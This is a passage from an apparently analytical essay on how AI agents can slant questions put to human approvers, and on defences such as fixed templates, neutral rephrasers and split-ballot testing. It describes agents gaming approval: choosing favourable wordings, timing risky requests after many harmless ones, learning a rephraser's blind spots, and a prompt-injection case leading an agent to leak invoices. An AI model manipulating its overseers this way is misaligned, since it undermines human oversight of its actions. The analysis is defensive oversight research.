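Bob also needs a reason not to object to everything. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that AI critics fabricated objections at rates of 0.8% to 1.7% on a set of tasks called ARC, but 3.0% to 10.7% on programming problems. If slanted questions are rare, even a low rate can make most of Bob's objections unjustified. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are slanted, and Bob objects to 40 of those and to 5% of the fair ones. About 48 of his 88 objections are then unjustified, and a busy judge may start to ignore him.

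Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues tried, a debater who makes or resists an objection without good reason risks losing the debate. When Bob objects, Alice can accept the objection, which then becomes part of her argument, or challenge it. If she challenges it, the next round can be about that objection, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

Limiting the length of arguments can also help a judge stay accurate. Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their training and rewarded it for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. With no limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and convinced the judge almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. With limits of up to 150 words, the judge stayed accurate for much longer than it had without a critic. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when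 the researchers rewarded it directly for correct answers. They warn that a short limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle point. This is less of a problem for a rival wording, which doesn't need to be longer than the question it replaces.

These results concern objections to solutions, and the judges were AI systems. In the nearest experiment with people, by Liu and colleagues, devices such as jargon moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, even though an opponent argued against that side. But the opponent's text was the same whether or not the other side used the devices, so the opponent could not point them out. The experiment shows that having an opponent isn't enough to prevent the effect, but it didn't test how much a right to object would help.

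Somebody also has to rule on disputed objections. If the judge does, the judge's answer to "Is Alice's question misleading?" will also depend on how that is worded, and a debater who could choose the wording would regain the old advantage. The developer would therefore have to set the wording in advance and use it in every debate.

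## Fixed question templates

A *template* is a question form that people write and test beforehand, with marked gaps for the details of each case. The asker may pick a form and fill its gaps, but can't add anything else. A developer who sets one wording in advance for every debate is using a very simple template.

### From free text to a form

Suppose the coding agent in the release example can word its own request. It might write, "The security repair your customers have been asking for is ready, and over 99% of tests pass. Is there any reason to hold it back?" Both statements are true, but the request draws attention to the waiting customers, omits the login page and leaves the employee to find an objection.

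A template for the same decision could look like this:

| Line on the form | Where the content comes from | What the employee reads |
|---|---|---|
| Faults repaired | Customer complaints log | 1 security flaw |
| Tests | Test log | 409 pass, 3 fail |
| Subject of failed tests | Test log | Old file format |
| Changes nobody has reviewed | Review log | Login page |
| Question | Fixed | Should this version go out now or wait? |
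| Answers | Fixed | Release now / Wait / I need to know more |

The agent writes none of these words. It asks for the form, and the company's own systems fill the gaps.

The source of the facts matters because an agent's summary can hide what makes an action harmful. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe an agent allowed to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead it to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send. The recipient and file name look fine. Their approval form quotes the user's original restriction, identifies the file and recipient from a trusted record, and states what the file contains. The system checks again if the action changes after the person reads the form.

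Hossain and colleagues tested four forms on 80 volunteers, who each decided on six unsafe requests and six legitimate ones.

| What the form showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
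| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from showing more recorded facts, and the further gain from organising them could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two forms. The facts on the forms were correct, which a real system can't guarantee. In a separate test, the program meant to supply these facts detected 89.2% of violations.

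Recorded facts also have to be understandable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports and finds that uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 of them. These requests show the command an agent wants to run but not what the command would do. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

### What the agent can still choose

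If the company allows ten templates, the agent can still pick the one that gets the most approvals. In the earlier best-of-*K* illustration, choosing from ten templates instead of 1,000 free wordings roughly halves the gain, so approval reaches 56% instead of 63%. Under the heavy-tailed curve, approval reaches 55% instead of 75%, because ten templates are unlikely to include a word that changes answers as much as "welfare" does.

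In practice, fixed templates may help less than this, because an agent can easily learn which of ten templates works best. Estimates based on 400 verdicts per template would correlate at about 0.85 with the true effects, enough for 55% approval. An agent with 1,000 free wordings and a mediocre proxy would get only slightly more, 56%. The company can remove this advantage by choosing the template for each kind of request itself.

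If the agent could enter free text in a template's gaps, it could again search for the most favorable wording. For example, it could choose between calling its patch a "workaround" and a "compatibility fix". A form with three gaps and five possible phrases for each has 125 versions, so ten such forms have 1,250. The company can prevent this by filling the gaps from records or from a short fixed list.

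The agent may also control the order of its requests. It could send a form about customer complaints just before the release form, unless the company fixes the order too.

When a question is asked may matter even more than how it is worded. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paid 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testers blocked 13.6% of these commands. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. That drop is about 0.7 SD, more than twice the gain from the best of 1,000 wordings in the illustration.

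Some of the drop may reflect differences between testers, since those who saw the most requests may have been the fastest to click. The testers also had no stake in the code, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing most approval requests with an automatic check. Even so, an agent that could time its requests might be much more likely to get a risky one approved if it sent fifty harmless ones first. A limit on the number of requests would prevent this, but a template would not.

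### Testing a form before use

A fixed template can also be slanted, which pushes every judge the same way. Chan and colleagues' scripted chatbot, for instance, asked every user questions with the same false premises. People therefore need to test a template for slant before an agent uses it.

Survey researchers have long used pretests to check their questions, although Schaeffer and Presser call the value of pretests "an article of faith". For decades, a pretest meant that a few interviewers tried out the questions and reported how it went. This revealed the interviewers' problems better than the respondents', and almost nobody studied whether it worked.

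Two newer methods are more systematic. In a cognitive interview, the researcher asks people how they understood a question, for example what they thought "health care provider" covered. In behaviour coding, observers count signs of trouble, such as requests for clarification. This identifies the troublesome questions but gives little information about what is wrong with them.

Both methods are better at finding confusion than slant, because someone can understand "welfare" without knowing that another phrase would have changed their answer. Finding a slant takes a split-ballot experiment. Schaeffer and Presser suggest one for researchers who want to replace an old agree-or-disagree question but still compare results with earlier surveys. They can put the old question to a random part of the sample and a choice between two statements to the rest, which also shows how much agreement bias affected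 the old answers. A company could retire a slanted template in the same way and then correct its past approval rates.

The UK's independent Electoral Commission checks that proposed referendum questions are clear and to the point, and that they neither mislead voters nor favour one answer. Its *Referendum on law-making powers of the National Assembly for Wales* (2010) describes problems that testing found in a draft question. The draft repeatedly mentioned "devolved areas", meaning subjects on which the Welsh Assembly could make laws, and some people read this as "deprived areas". Others thought "Do you agree" meant "Do you agree with me", which made it harder to say no. A few people who had understood the issue became unsure of it after reading the question.

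Even so, a large majority of the people in the test could vote as they intended. Although the assessment took about ten weeks, the Commission had no time to test parts of its own redraft. It also had no power to change the substance of the question, only its wording. Someone who tests templates for a company would have the same limit if the agent or its developer decided what to ask about.

### The 2016 referendum question

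The best-known change came before the UK's referendum on membership of the European Union. The question in an earlier bill was whether voters thought the country "should be a member". According to the New Statesman (2013), the Commission warned that this wording could be confusing, because a few people didn't know whether the UK was already a member. The question in the later bill was "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers "Yes" and "No".

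The Electoral Commission (2015) tested the proposed question for the UK's EU referendum in 5 focus groups and 89 interviews and found that it was easy to understand. However, some people saw it as biased because it mentioned only remaining and because "yes" meant keeping things as they were. The Commission recommended adding "or leave the European Union" to the question and changing the answers from "Yes" and "No" to "Remain" and "Leave", and the government accepted the recommendation.

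Number Cruncher Politics' *UK EU referendum* compares two polls that had tried both kinds of question on split samples.

| Polling company | Lead for staying in, "Yes" or "No" | Lead for staying in, both options named |
|---|---|---|
| ICM, May 2015 | 18 points | 10 points |
| ComRes, June 2015 | 27 points | 18 points |

A change of eight or nine points in the lead equals about four voters in a hundred switching sides, or roughly 0.1 SD. In June 2016, the UK voted to leave by 52% to 48%, a margin smaller than the effect in either poll. The old question still might not have reversed the result, because Number Cruncher Politics had cautioned that the effect might change once people paid more attention to the issue, and by the time of the vote they had been through a long campaign.

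The polls also can't show which question was fairer. Murray points out in *How much does the referendum question matter?* that testing can only establish whether voters see a question as neutral, because nobody knows the "true" level of support. But a company asking a factual question can mix in releases whose quality it already knows and see whether a form leads judges to approve too many faulty ones or reject too many sound ones.

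Comparing verdicts can show whether a question's wording sways judges only if the same wording is used many times. An 80% chance of detecting a four-percentage-point difference between two wordings would take about 2,400 verdicts on each. A wording that an agent writes for one request and never reuses can't be tested this way.

A question template that is neutral for one subject may be slanted for another. Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence* describes testing the question "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" on 265 people in Scotland. The final version dropped "Do you agree" but kept the answers "Yes" and "No". Democratic Audit's *The EU Referendum Bill raises important questions* notes that people in the Scottish test did not raise the concerns about bias that arose over the EU question, and suggests that the word "remain" may have prompted those concerns.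 So a company that has tested "Should we [action]?" with "publish this version" should test it again before using it with "keep the current supplier".

### Leading questions in court

Courts restrict leading questions, which suggest their own answer, such as "The car was red, wasn't it?" Under *Rule 611* (2010) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, lawyers should generally not ask leading questions of a witness they have called themselves, but they may ordinarily do so when cross-examining the other side's witness.

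*§ 20.03 Leading Questions* explains that the law assumes a witness is less susceptible to suggestion under cross-examination. Where that assumption fails, the court can forbid leading questions. For example, if a patient suing a doctor calls the doctor as a witness, the doctor's own lawyer conducts the cross-examination but should not ask leading questions, because the witness is on the lawyer's side.

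The rule against leading questions depends on the relationship between the two people as well as on the wording. An employee who uses an agent every day and usually trusts it is more like a friendly witness than a hostile one, which is a reason to forbid the agent from asking leading questions. In a debate, Alice and Bob could still ask each other leading questions, since each has every reason to resist. Leading a judge could do more damage than leading a witness, because the judge's answer is itself the decision rather than evidence for somebody else to weigh.

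The American rule on leading questions is fairly weak. The committee that drafted it noted that appeals courts almost never overturned a result because of such questions, and deliberately worded the rule as guidance. A company's software could enforce a template much more strictly by refusing to send any question that doesn't match it.

English courts go further for child witnesses. In a pilot scheme that began in 2014, the judge and lawyers met before each trial to set limits on the questioning, and the judge could review draft questions. *Examining children in English High Courts with and without implementation of reforms*, by Henderson, Andrews and Lamb, compared 43 pilot cases with 44 others. In the pilot cases, 10% of the defence lawyers' questions were suggestive, compared with 27% in the others.

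In the pilot, lawyers partly replaced suggestive questions with questions that limit the possible answers, such as "Was the car red?" Henderson and colleagues consider these less harmful than suggestive questions but still risky for children. An AI system that could no longer ask the kind of question that worked best would probably also switch to the most useful kind still available. The judges in the pilot had volunteered, so they may have been unusually keen to make it work.

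### What a fixed form costs

Some questions won't fit any template. An agent might discover that a software licence forbids sales in one country, when none of the forms has a line for licences. The company could add a free-text form for other questions, but an agent rewarded for approvals would have a reason to claim that no other form fitted. Sending every free-text request to a second person would reduce that incentive.

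A form can also leave out a detail that matters. An employee who reads "3 tests fail" doesn't learn that one of the failures would charge customers twice. Adding more lines helps only if people read them. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, decisions took more than twice as long with the full log as with the short description. In Wales, the Commission found that some people would skip a densely worded introduction and then not understand the question.

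People may also stop reading a form they have seen many times. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool different versions of a consent request. The more the request resembled a familiar software licence, the more blindly users accepted it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), warn that people who keep approving an agent's requests may do so out of fatigue rather than preference.

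Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Familiarity may explain part of this difference, but most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and a plan gives people more to disagree with. The wording can't sway users who approve without reading, but the agent gets their approval anyway.

### When the cost is worth paying

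A template that hides relevant facts could do more harm than the slanted wording it prevents. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people's approval rate for unsafe requests was 22.5 percentage points higher with the short description than with the full log. In the illustration, the most effective of 1,000 wordings raised approval by 13 points. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that a company should worry at least as much about what a form shows as about how it is worded. A form that shows the judge more than the agent would have mentioned is probably worth having even if wording matters very little.

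Templates suit decisions that come up often, can do serious harm and depend on facts that computers already record. Examples include deleting files, paying invoices and publishing software. People must also receive few enough requests to read each one. Automatic screening could help by handling routine requests and leaving the templates for decisions that need a person. In Anthropic's study, its automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

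The rules can also be looser for judges who are harder to sway. ICCA's *Section 28*, a guide for English lawyers, says that for witnesses aged 16 to 18, one pilot court generally accepts a list of topics instead of the exact questions. A company could let an agent word its own questions to a specialist, as long as the questions covered the failed tests and any unreviewed changes.

Fixed templates are hardest to use in debate, because nobody can predict which small question an argument will end on. A developer could still fix the outer form of the question, such as "Which of these two statements is correct?", and have each debater supply one statement. Neither debater could then slant the question itself or leave out the other's answer. But the debaters would still choose the wording of their statements, so somebody would have to check it during the debate.

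## Neutral rephrasers and asking in several ways

A *neutral rephraser* is a separate person or model that restates the asker's question before the judge sees it. Unlike a template, it can handle questions nobody foresaw, such as one about a debater's statement on one software library. A company can also ask the same question in several ways and compare the answers.

### One question through the pipeline

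The asker submits a question and the rephraser restates it. A checker, which may be another model, compares the two versions and rejects the restatement if the meaning has changed. The judge sees only a restatement that passes. The table shows these steps applied to the coding agent's slanted request from the release example.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent submits a question | "The security repair your customers have been asking for is ready, and over 99% of tests pass. Is there any reason to hold it back?" |
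| The rephraser restates it | "A new version includes a security repair that customers have asked for. Over 99% of tests pass and under 1% fail. Should it go out now or wait?" |
| The checker compares the two | Same facts, same release, same two outcomes |
| The judge answers | "Now" or "Wait" |

The employee no longer has to come up with an objection, and can see that some tests fail. But the unreviewed login page is still missing from the restatement, because the agent left it out.

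Strictly speaking, the restatement also changes the meaning. An employee with doubts could honestly answer "none I can name" to the agent's question and "wait" to the restatement. A checker that required identical meaning would reject the restatement and keep the slanted question. The company therefore has to decide where the burden of proof lies, and tell the checker to compare the facts and the decision rather than the form of the question.

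A rephraser can also fail in a simpler way, by misunderstanding the question. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol received the opening of a survey question without its answer options, misunderstood it, and wrote five versions that didn't fit the options. When it also saw the options, all five versions worked. A rephraser should therefore see everything the judge will see, including the answer buttons. In that study, a model checked only whether the options made sense as answers, so a slanted question could have passed.

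*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) checked paraphrases more strictly, against a fixed list of forbidden changes in scope or strength, such as replacing "should" with "necessary". Of 108 paraphrases in an existing dataset, 19 failed.

### Slant that looks like content

A rephraser can replace loaded words, but slant often lies elsewhere, such as in what the question assumes. "How much did the reviewer's change slow the program down?" assumes that the change slowed the program down, and so does a faithful restatement such as "By how much did the change reduce the program's speed?" To remove the assumption, the rephraser would have to ask whether the change affected the speed at all. It would do this only if it had information that nobody had established the slowdown.

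A neutral rephraser also lets through a one-sided selection of facts, because each fact is true and relevant. The company could give the rephraser the whole file and let it add what the agent left out. But the rephraser would then choose what the judge reads, so the company would have to trust it with the power taken from the agent. For facts that computers already record, a fixed list of what to show the judge is safer.

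Language models have also been poor at spotting slant. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) asked three models whether edits to Wikipedia broke the site's rules on neutral language. The best result was 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The models relied heavily on strongly opinionated words. They flagged "brilliant", but also a sentence that only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. A slanted question such as "Is there any reason to block this release?" contains no strongly opinionated word, so models might miss it. Today's models are far more capable and may do better, but the task is hard for people as well. The paper cites older research in which people identified the biased word in a Wikipedia edit only 37% of the time.

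### Details that disappear

Wikipedia also supplied the data for early work on automatic neutral rewriting. *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019) collected 180,000 sentence pairs, each showing a sentence before and after an editor made it more neutral. Ashkinaze and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 200 biased edits from this collection and compared its versions with the editors'.

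GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but those made up only 37% of all the words it removed. It changed about 14 words per edit, counting additions, while the editors changed about four. In one case the editor had deleted only "unfortunately", and GPT-4 made many other changes as well. With the simpler of two prompts, telling GPT-4 to change only what was necessary raised the share of its removals that matched the editors' from 37% to 47%, but lowered the share of the editors' removals that it caught from 77% to 67%.

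A rephraser's needless changes matter more in a request for approval than in an encyclopedia. If the agent writes that the failed tests concern "an old file format that two hospitals still use", and a rephraser shortens this to "an old file format", the judge loses the best reason to wait. Alarming language can also be accurate. "This will permanently delete customer records" sounds more emotional than "This will remove some records", but it tells the judge more.

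A rephraser may even remove the point of a statement. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that extensive use of AI moved essays from arguing for or against something to taking a neutral position. In a debate, each statement has to take a side, so a rephraser that did this would delete the claim the judge is supposed to assess.

### The rephraser's own tilt

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models by asking them to draft or improve social media posts on contested subjects. The models were told to preserve the writer's voice and meaning, and automatic classifiers compared each writer's position before and after. On most subjects, all the models shifted the writers' positions in a consistent direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism.

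A model's own opinion only roughly predicted how it slanted posts (a correlation of 0.41). On atheism, the models expressed a favourable opinion when asked directly but made other people's posts less favourable. A company therefore can't reliably predict how a rephraser will slant a question about a release by asking it for its opinion of the release. Improving a post is a different task from making a question neutral, so a rephraser with better instructions might slant less.

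A fixed bias in the rephraser's wording is less dangerous than letting the asker choose the words freely, because the bias doesn't automatically favour whoever gains from the verdict. It could do so if the rephraser is also rewarded when the judge approves. The company should reward the rephraser for accuracy and neutrality, whatever the judge decides.

### An asker that learns the rephraser

During training, the asker gets feedback on which of its rephrased questions lead to approvals, so it can learn which slants survive rephrasing, much as it could learn a judge's habits.

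Suppose a rephraser neutralises 95% of slanted wordings completely and passes the other 5% on unchanged. It would look excellent in a test on ordinary questions. But an asker with 1,000 wordings can still pick the best of the about 50 that get through. In the earlier illustration, where wording effects had a spread of 0.10 SD, the best of 1,000 wordings raised approval from 50% to 63%. The best of 50 raises it to 59%, so the rephraser removes only about a third of the asker's gain.

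The company should therefore test the rephraser on questions that an asker has optimised against it. It could also choose at random from several rephrasers, so that a slanted wording would have to get past all of them to work reliably, though this helps only if they miss different kinds of slant. An asker might also try to give the rephraser instructions, for example by writing that the question's exact wording is a legal requirement, and the rephraser would have to ignore them.

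### Questions that no wording makes neutral

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) treats a neutral yes-or-no question as impossible, because such a question has to name one of the two answers. "Is this a courts question?" names one legal category, and "Should this version go out?" names one outcome. A question that lists every option can be neutral, and the paper's benchmark, FramingQA, uses such questions as its baseline.

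Kim and colleagues tested nine language models, but no people, on differently worded questions about the same facts in law, finance and medicine. The models were right 55% to 62% of the time on neutral multiple-choice questions, 70% to 90% when the question pointed to the right answer, and 48% to 62% when it pointed to a wrong one.

On yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was between 52% and 61%, and no model answered every version of any case correctly. Getting every version right is a very strict standard, because each case had about 63 of them. A judge who was right 95% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get all 63 right in only about 4% of cases. Some versions also used confusing negatives or added a misleading reason. The models weren't among today's strongest and had to answer without reasoning first.

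Naming both outcomes, as in "Should it go out now or wait?", removes one source of slant, but the order of the outcomes can still slant the answer. Rewording also can't settle what happens if the employee doesn't answer.

### What rephrasing does to models and people

The best evidence that a separate rephraser can help comes from a UK AISI study of language models rather than human judges. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions and turned each into ten statements of varying confidence. For example, "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" became "I believe that couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds".

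Three models answered all the versions, and two models graded the answers. Questions produced almost no sycophancy, while statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the grading scale. Sycophancy also rose when the user sounded more certain or wrote in the first person.

Dubois and colleagues then tried turning the statements back into questions.

| What happened before the model answered | Estimated sycophancy (higher means more) |
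|---|---|
| Nothing that should reduce sycophancy | 1.13 |
| The researchers told it not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| It restated the statement as a question itself | 0.16 |
| A separate model restated it, and the answering model saw only the question | −0.55 |

The estimates come from a statistical model in which zero is the average across conditions. The separate rephraser probably worked best because the answering model never saw the user's opinion. The same arrangement could hide an asker's opinion from a judge.

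People may not respond as the models did. The questions also had no clear right answers, so the study can't show whether less sycophantic answers were more accurate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary lists questions with a factually correct answer as a subject for future work. The paper warns that automatic rephrasing could subtly change what a user meant.

In the first experiment in *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026), an OpenAI model replaced emotive words in ten headlines and subheadings from the liberal broadcaster MSNBC, for example changing "attack" to "criticism". The 176 Republican participants trusted the new versions no more than the originals and found them no less biased. Simulated Republicans, run on six language models, rated the new versions clearly better on every measure. A company that tested its rephraser only on simulated judges could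 therefore conclude that it worked when it had no effect on people.

In the second experiment, the model could restructure whole sentences and used a more conservative style. Conservatives trusted the rewritten headlines 0.37 points more on a seven-point scale. But other conservatives compared the old and new versions, and in 38.1% of their judgements they thought a factual claim had changed, against 24.0% for the simple word swaps. These rewrites suited one audience, so they weren't neutral, and the study measured trust in headlines, not answers to questions.

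Other studies asked people how neutral a rewritten text seemed. Ashkinaze and colleagues' 147 participants judged GPT-4's version more neutral than the Wikipedia editor's about 70% of the time. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025), people rated a model's revised survey questions as slightly clearer and slightly less biased than the originals. The average clarity rating was 3.97 for the revised questions and 3.87 for the originals. A text can seem neutral and still sway answers, so neither result shows that rephrasing protects a judge.

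*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured people's answers to supposedly equivalent wordings. Fifteen participants rated how harmful certain requests to an AI system were, and their average ratings differed between wordings by 17.7 points on a 100-point scale. But the study tested only two pairs of wordings, and just one showed a significant difference. The paper also reports that only about 13% of participants moved by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with such a large average difference.

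None of these studies tested whether a rephraser makes people's verdicts depend less on the asker's wording.

### Several restatements

A company that doesn't trust any single restatement could collect several, give each to a different judge and combine the verdicts. This removes only the tilts that differ between restatements. If the restatements share a tilt *c*, and their individual tilts have a spread of *u* around it, the average of *n* restatements has a tilt of about

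*c* ± *u*/√*n*

Suppose *c* and *u* are both 0.10 SD. The individual part shrinks to 0.05 SD with four restatements and to 0.01 SD with a hundred. The shared part stays at 0.10 SD however many restatements the company buys, which is enough to raise approval from 50% to 54%.

If all the rephrasers are language models, they are likely to share tilts. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies had largely similar tilts, perhaps because they learned from much the same text. People's tilts may be less alike. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that people revising their own writing made smaller changes that went in varied directions. The tilts in several people's restatements may therefore average out better, though using people costs more. Neither people nor models restore a fact that the asker left out of the original.

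### Opposite frames

A company could use two wordings slanted in opposite directions instead of looking for a neutral one. For example, half the judges might read that 80% of tests pass, and the other half that 20% fail. The slants cancel only if they are equally strong. The table assumes that a neutral question would get 50% approval.

| Shift from the positive wording | Shift from the negative wording | Approval, positive | Approval, negative | Average |
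|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.20 SD | −0.20 SD | 58% | 42% | 50% |
| +0.30 SD | −0.10 SD | 62% | 46% | 54% |

The company can measure the gap between the two wordings, but the gap is about 16 points in both rows. The company therefore can't tell from the gap which row applies or whether the average is neutral. An asker that wrote both versions would prefer the second row, where the positive wording is strong and the negative one is weak, so someone else should write the opposing version.

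Averaging also makes little sense when the two questions place the burden of proof differently. The two release questions led to 90 and 30 releases per hundred employees. The average, 60, splits the doubtful employees in half. It doesn't show what they would have decided under a neutral question, because their answer depends on how much certainty the company wants.

Showing both frames to the same judge takes less effort. "409 tests pass and 3 fail" takes hardly longer to read than either half alone. This also works for emphasis, as in "Customers are waiting for the security repair, and nobody has reviewed the login change." The judge sees both considerations, but one of them still has to come first.

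### Random order

If the company's software shuffles the order of questions or answers, the asker can't pick the order that suits it, but the order still affects each judge. In the Gallup poll, 53% of people trusted Clinton when they were asked about him first, and 59% did when they were asked about Gore first. Shuffling the order would give an overall figure of about 56%, which mixes the two reactions and isn't necessarily what people would say without any influence.

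Shuffling the questions protects least when the asker can add new ones. Suppose asking about customers' complaints first raises approval of a release from 50% to 60%, and asking about them afterwards has no effect. With the order shuffled, half the judges are still asked about the complaints first, so approval is 55% and the asker keeps half its gain. To remove the effect, a company would have to leave out the question about complaints or ask it only after the judge had decided.

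For a single release, shuffling the order can replace a bias with chance. If a judge would approve under one order and refuse under the other, the verdict depends on which order the software randomly picks.

### When the versions disagree

Conflicting answers to different versions of a question are a reason to look more closely. If all hundred employees in the release example answered both questions, 40 would give answers that lead to the same outcome each time. The other 60 would give answers that lead to a release under one question and a delay under the other, which identifies them as the doubters. The company could show them the unreviewed login change or bring in a specialist instead of averaging their answers.

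Disagreement between two judges is harder to interpret. If a matter is evenly balanced and both judges read the same neutral question, they will disagree half the time. If one instead reads the asker's best wording out of 1,000 and the other reads an equally strong wording in the opposite direction, they will disagree 53% of the time, so the disagreement rate barely reflects the slant. But if 95% of judges would approve under a neutral wording, two judges reading it will disagree less than 10% of the time. A disagreement therefore suggests that the question is close, and wording matters most on close questions.

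The company also needs to know how often answers change when the question stays the same. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models medical questions and summaries of the relevant trials. When the models answered the same positively worded question twice, their conclusions agreed 76.2% of the time. When one question was positive and the other negative, such as whether a treatment works and whether it doesn't, the conclusions agreed 72.0% of the time. The opposite wording added some disagreement, but about 85% of the total would probably have occurred even with identical wording.

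How often answers conflict also depends on the kind of question. In the experiment by Hwang and colleagues, GPT-5 gave conflicting answers on 2.1% of items when judging whether a text was toxic, but on 10.7% when judging whether a response gave real help with a forbidden task. A company that sent every case with conflicting answers to a specialist would need far more specialists for some kinds of work than for others.

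### When the versions agree

Agreement across several wordings of a question is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge may make the same error on each. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time and answers five versions of a yes-or-no question. Five matching answers would be right almost 99% of the time if the errors were independent, but only 70% of the time, the same as a single answer, if the judge makes the same error on every version.

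The FramingQA results suggest that errors cluster within cases, at least for models. Each multiple-choice case had nine versions that pointed to the right answer, and Llama 3.1 70B answered about 70% of these versions correctly. If its errors were independent, it would have got all nine right in about 4% of cases, but it did so in 60%. In the other 40%, it was wrong on about three-quarters of the versions. Asking such a judge again in different words would often produce the same mistake.

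A simpler reason people could repeat a mistake is that every version of the question leaves out the same fact. If no version of the release question mentions the problem with the login page, a hundred employees can all approve the release without knowing about it. An asker that loses reward whenever people's answers differ between versions would have an incentive to look for questions like this, where the missing fact leads people to answer "yes" to every version.

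### How to measure success

A company could test how much protection a rephraser gives by starting with two wordings that it knows produce different answers. It would randomly assign judges to four groups and show each group one wording, either an original or its rephrased version. If the gap in answers between the two wordings falls from 20 percentage points to 6 after rephrasing, 30% of the effect remains. Reliably detecting a 6-point gap would take about 1,100 judges in each of the rephrased groups. The company should repeat the test with wordings chosen to keep their effect after rephrasing.

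A rephraser could score perfectly on this measure by turning every request into "Should this go out?" and deleting the facts. So the company also needs to measure how often a restatement changes the meaning. People who know the subject could compare the two versions and mark each fact the rephraser added, lost or altered. Including some pairs with no real difference would show how often these reviewers raise false alarms. *UnBias-Plus* (2026), a recent tool for rewriting biased text, includes measures of invented content and needless edits, but its evaluation used another language model as the judge.

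The two measures together show whether the rephraser is worth using. In a thousand borderline releases, an asker who uses the best of 1,000 wordings gains about 130 approvals. A rephraser that leaves 30% of the effect cuts this to about 40, preventing 90. Suppose half of all changes in meaning lead to the wrong verdict, and the company considers those verdicts as bad as approvals won by slanted wording. The rephraser then does more harm than good if it changes the meaning of more than about 18% of requests. Feroz and Kunst's reviewers reported that even simple word swaps changed facts more often than that, although they may have counted changes that wouldn't affect a verdict.

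The remaining drawback is the extra time judges need. The median time for the clearest form in Hossain and colleagues' experiment was about 33 seconds. At that rate, an employee who answers forty requests a day needs 22 minutes, and answering two versions of each would take 44. Repeating only one request in ten, in a different wording and some days later, would add about two minutes a day. Twenty employees would still produce 1,200 repeated answers in three working weeks.
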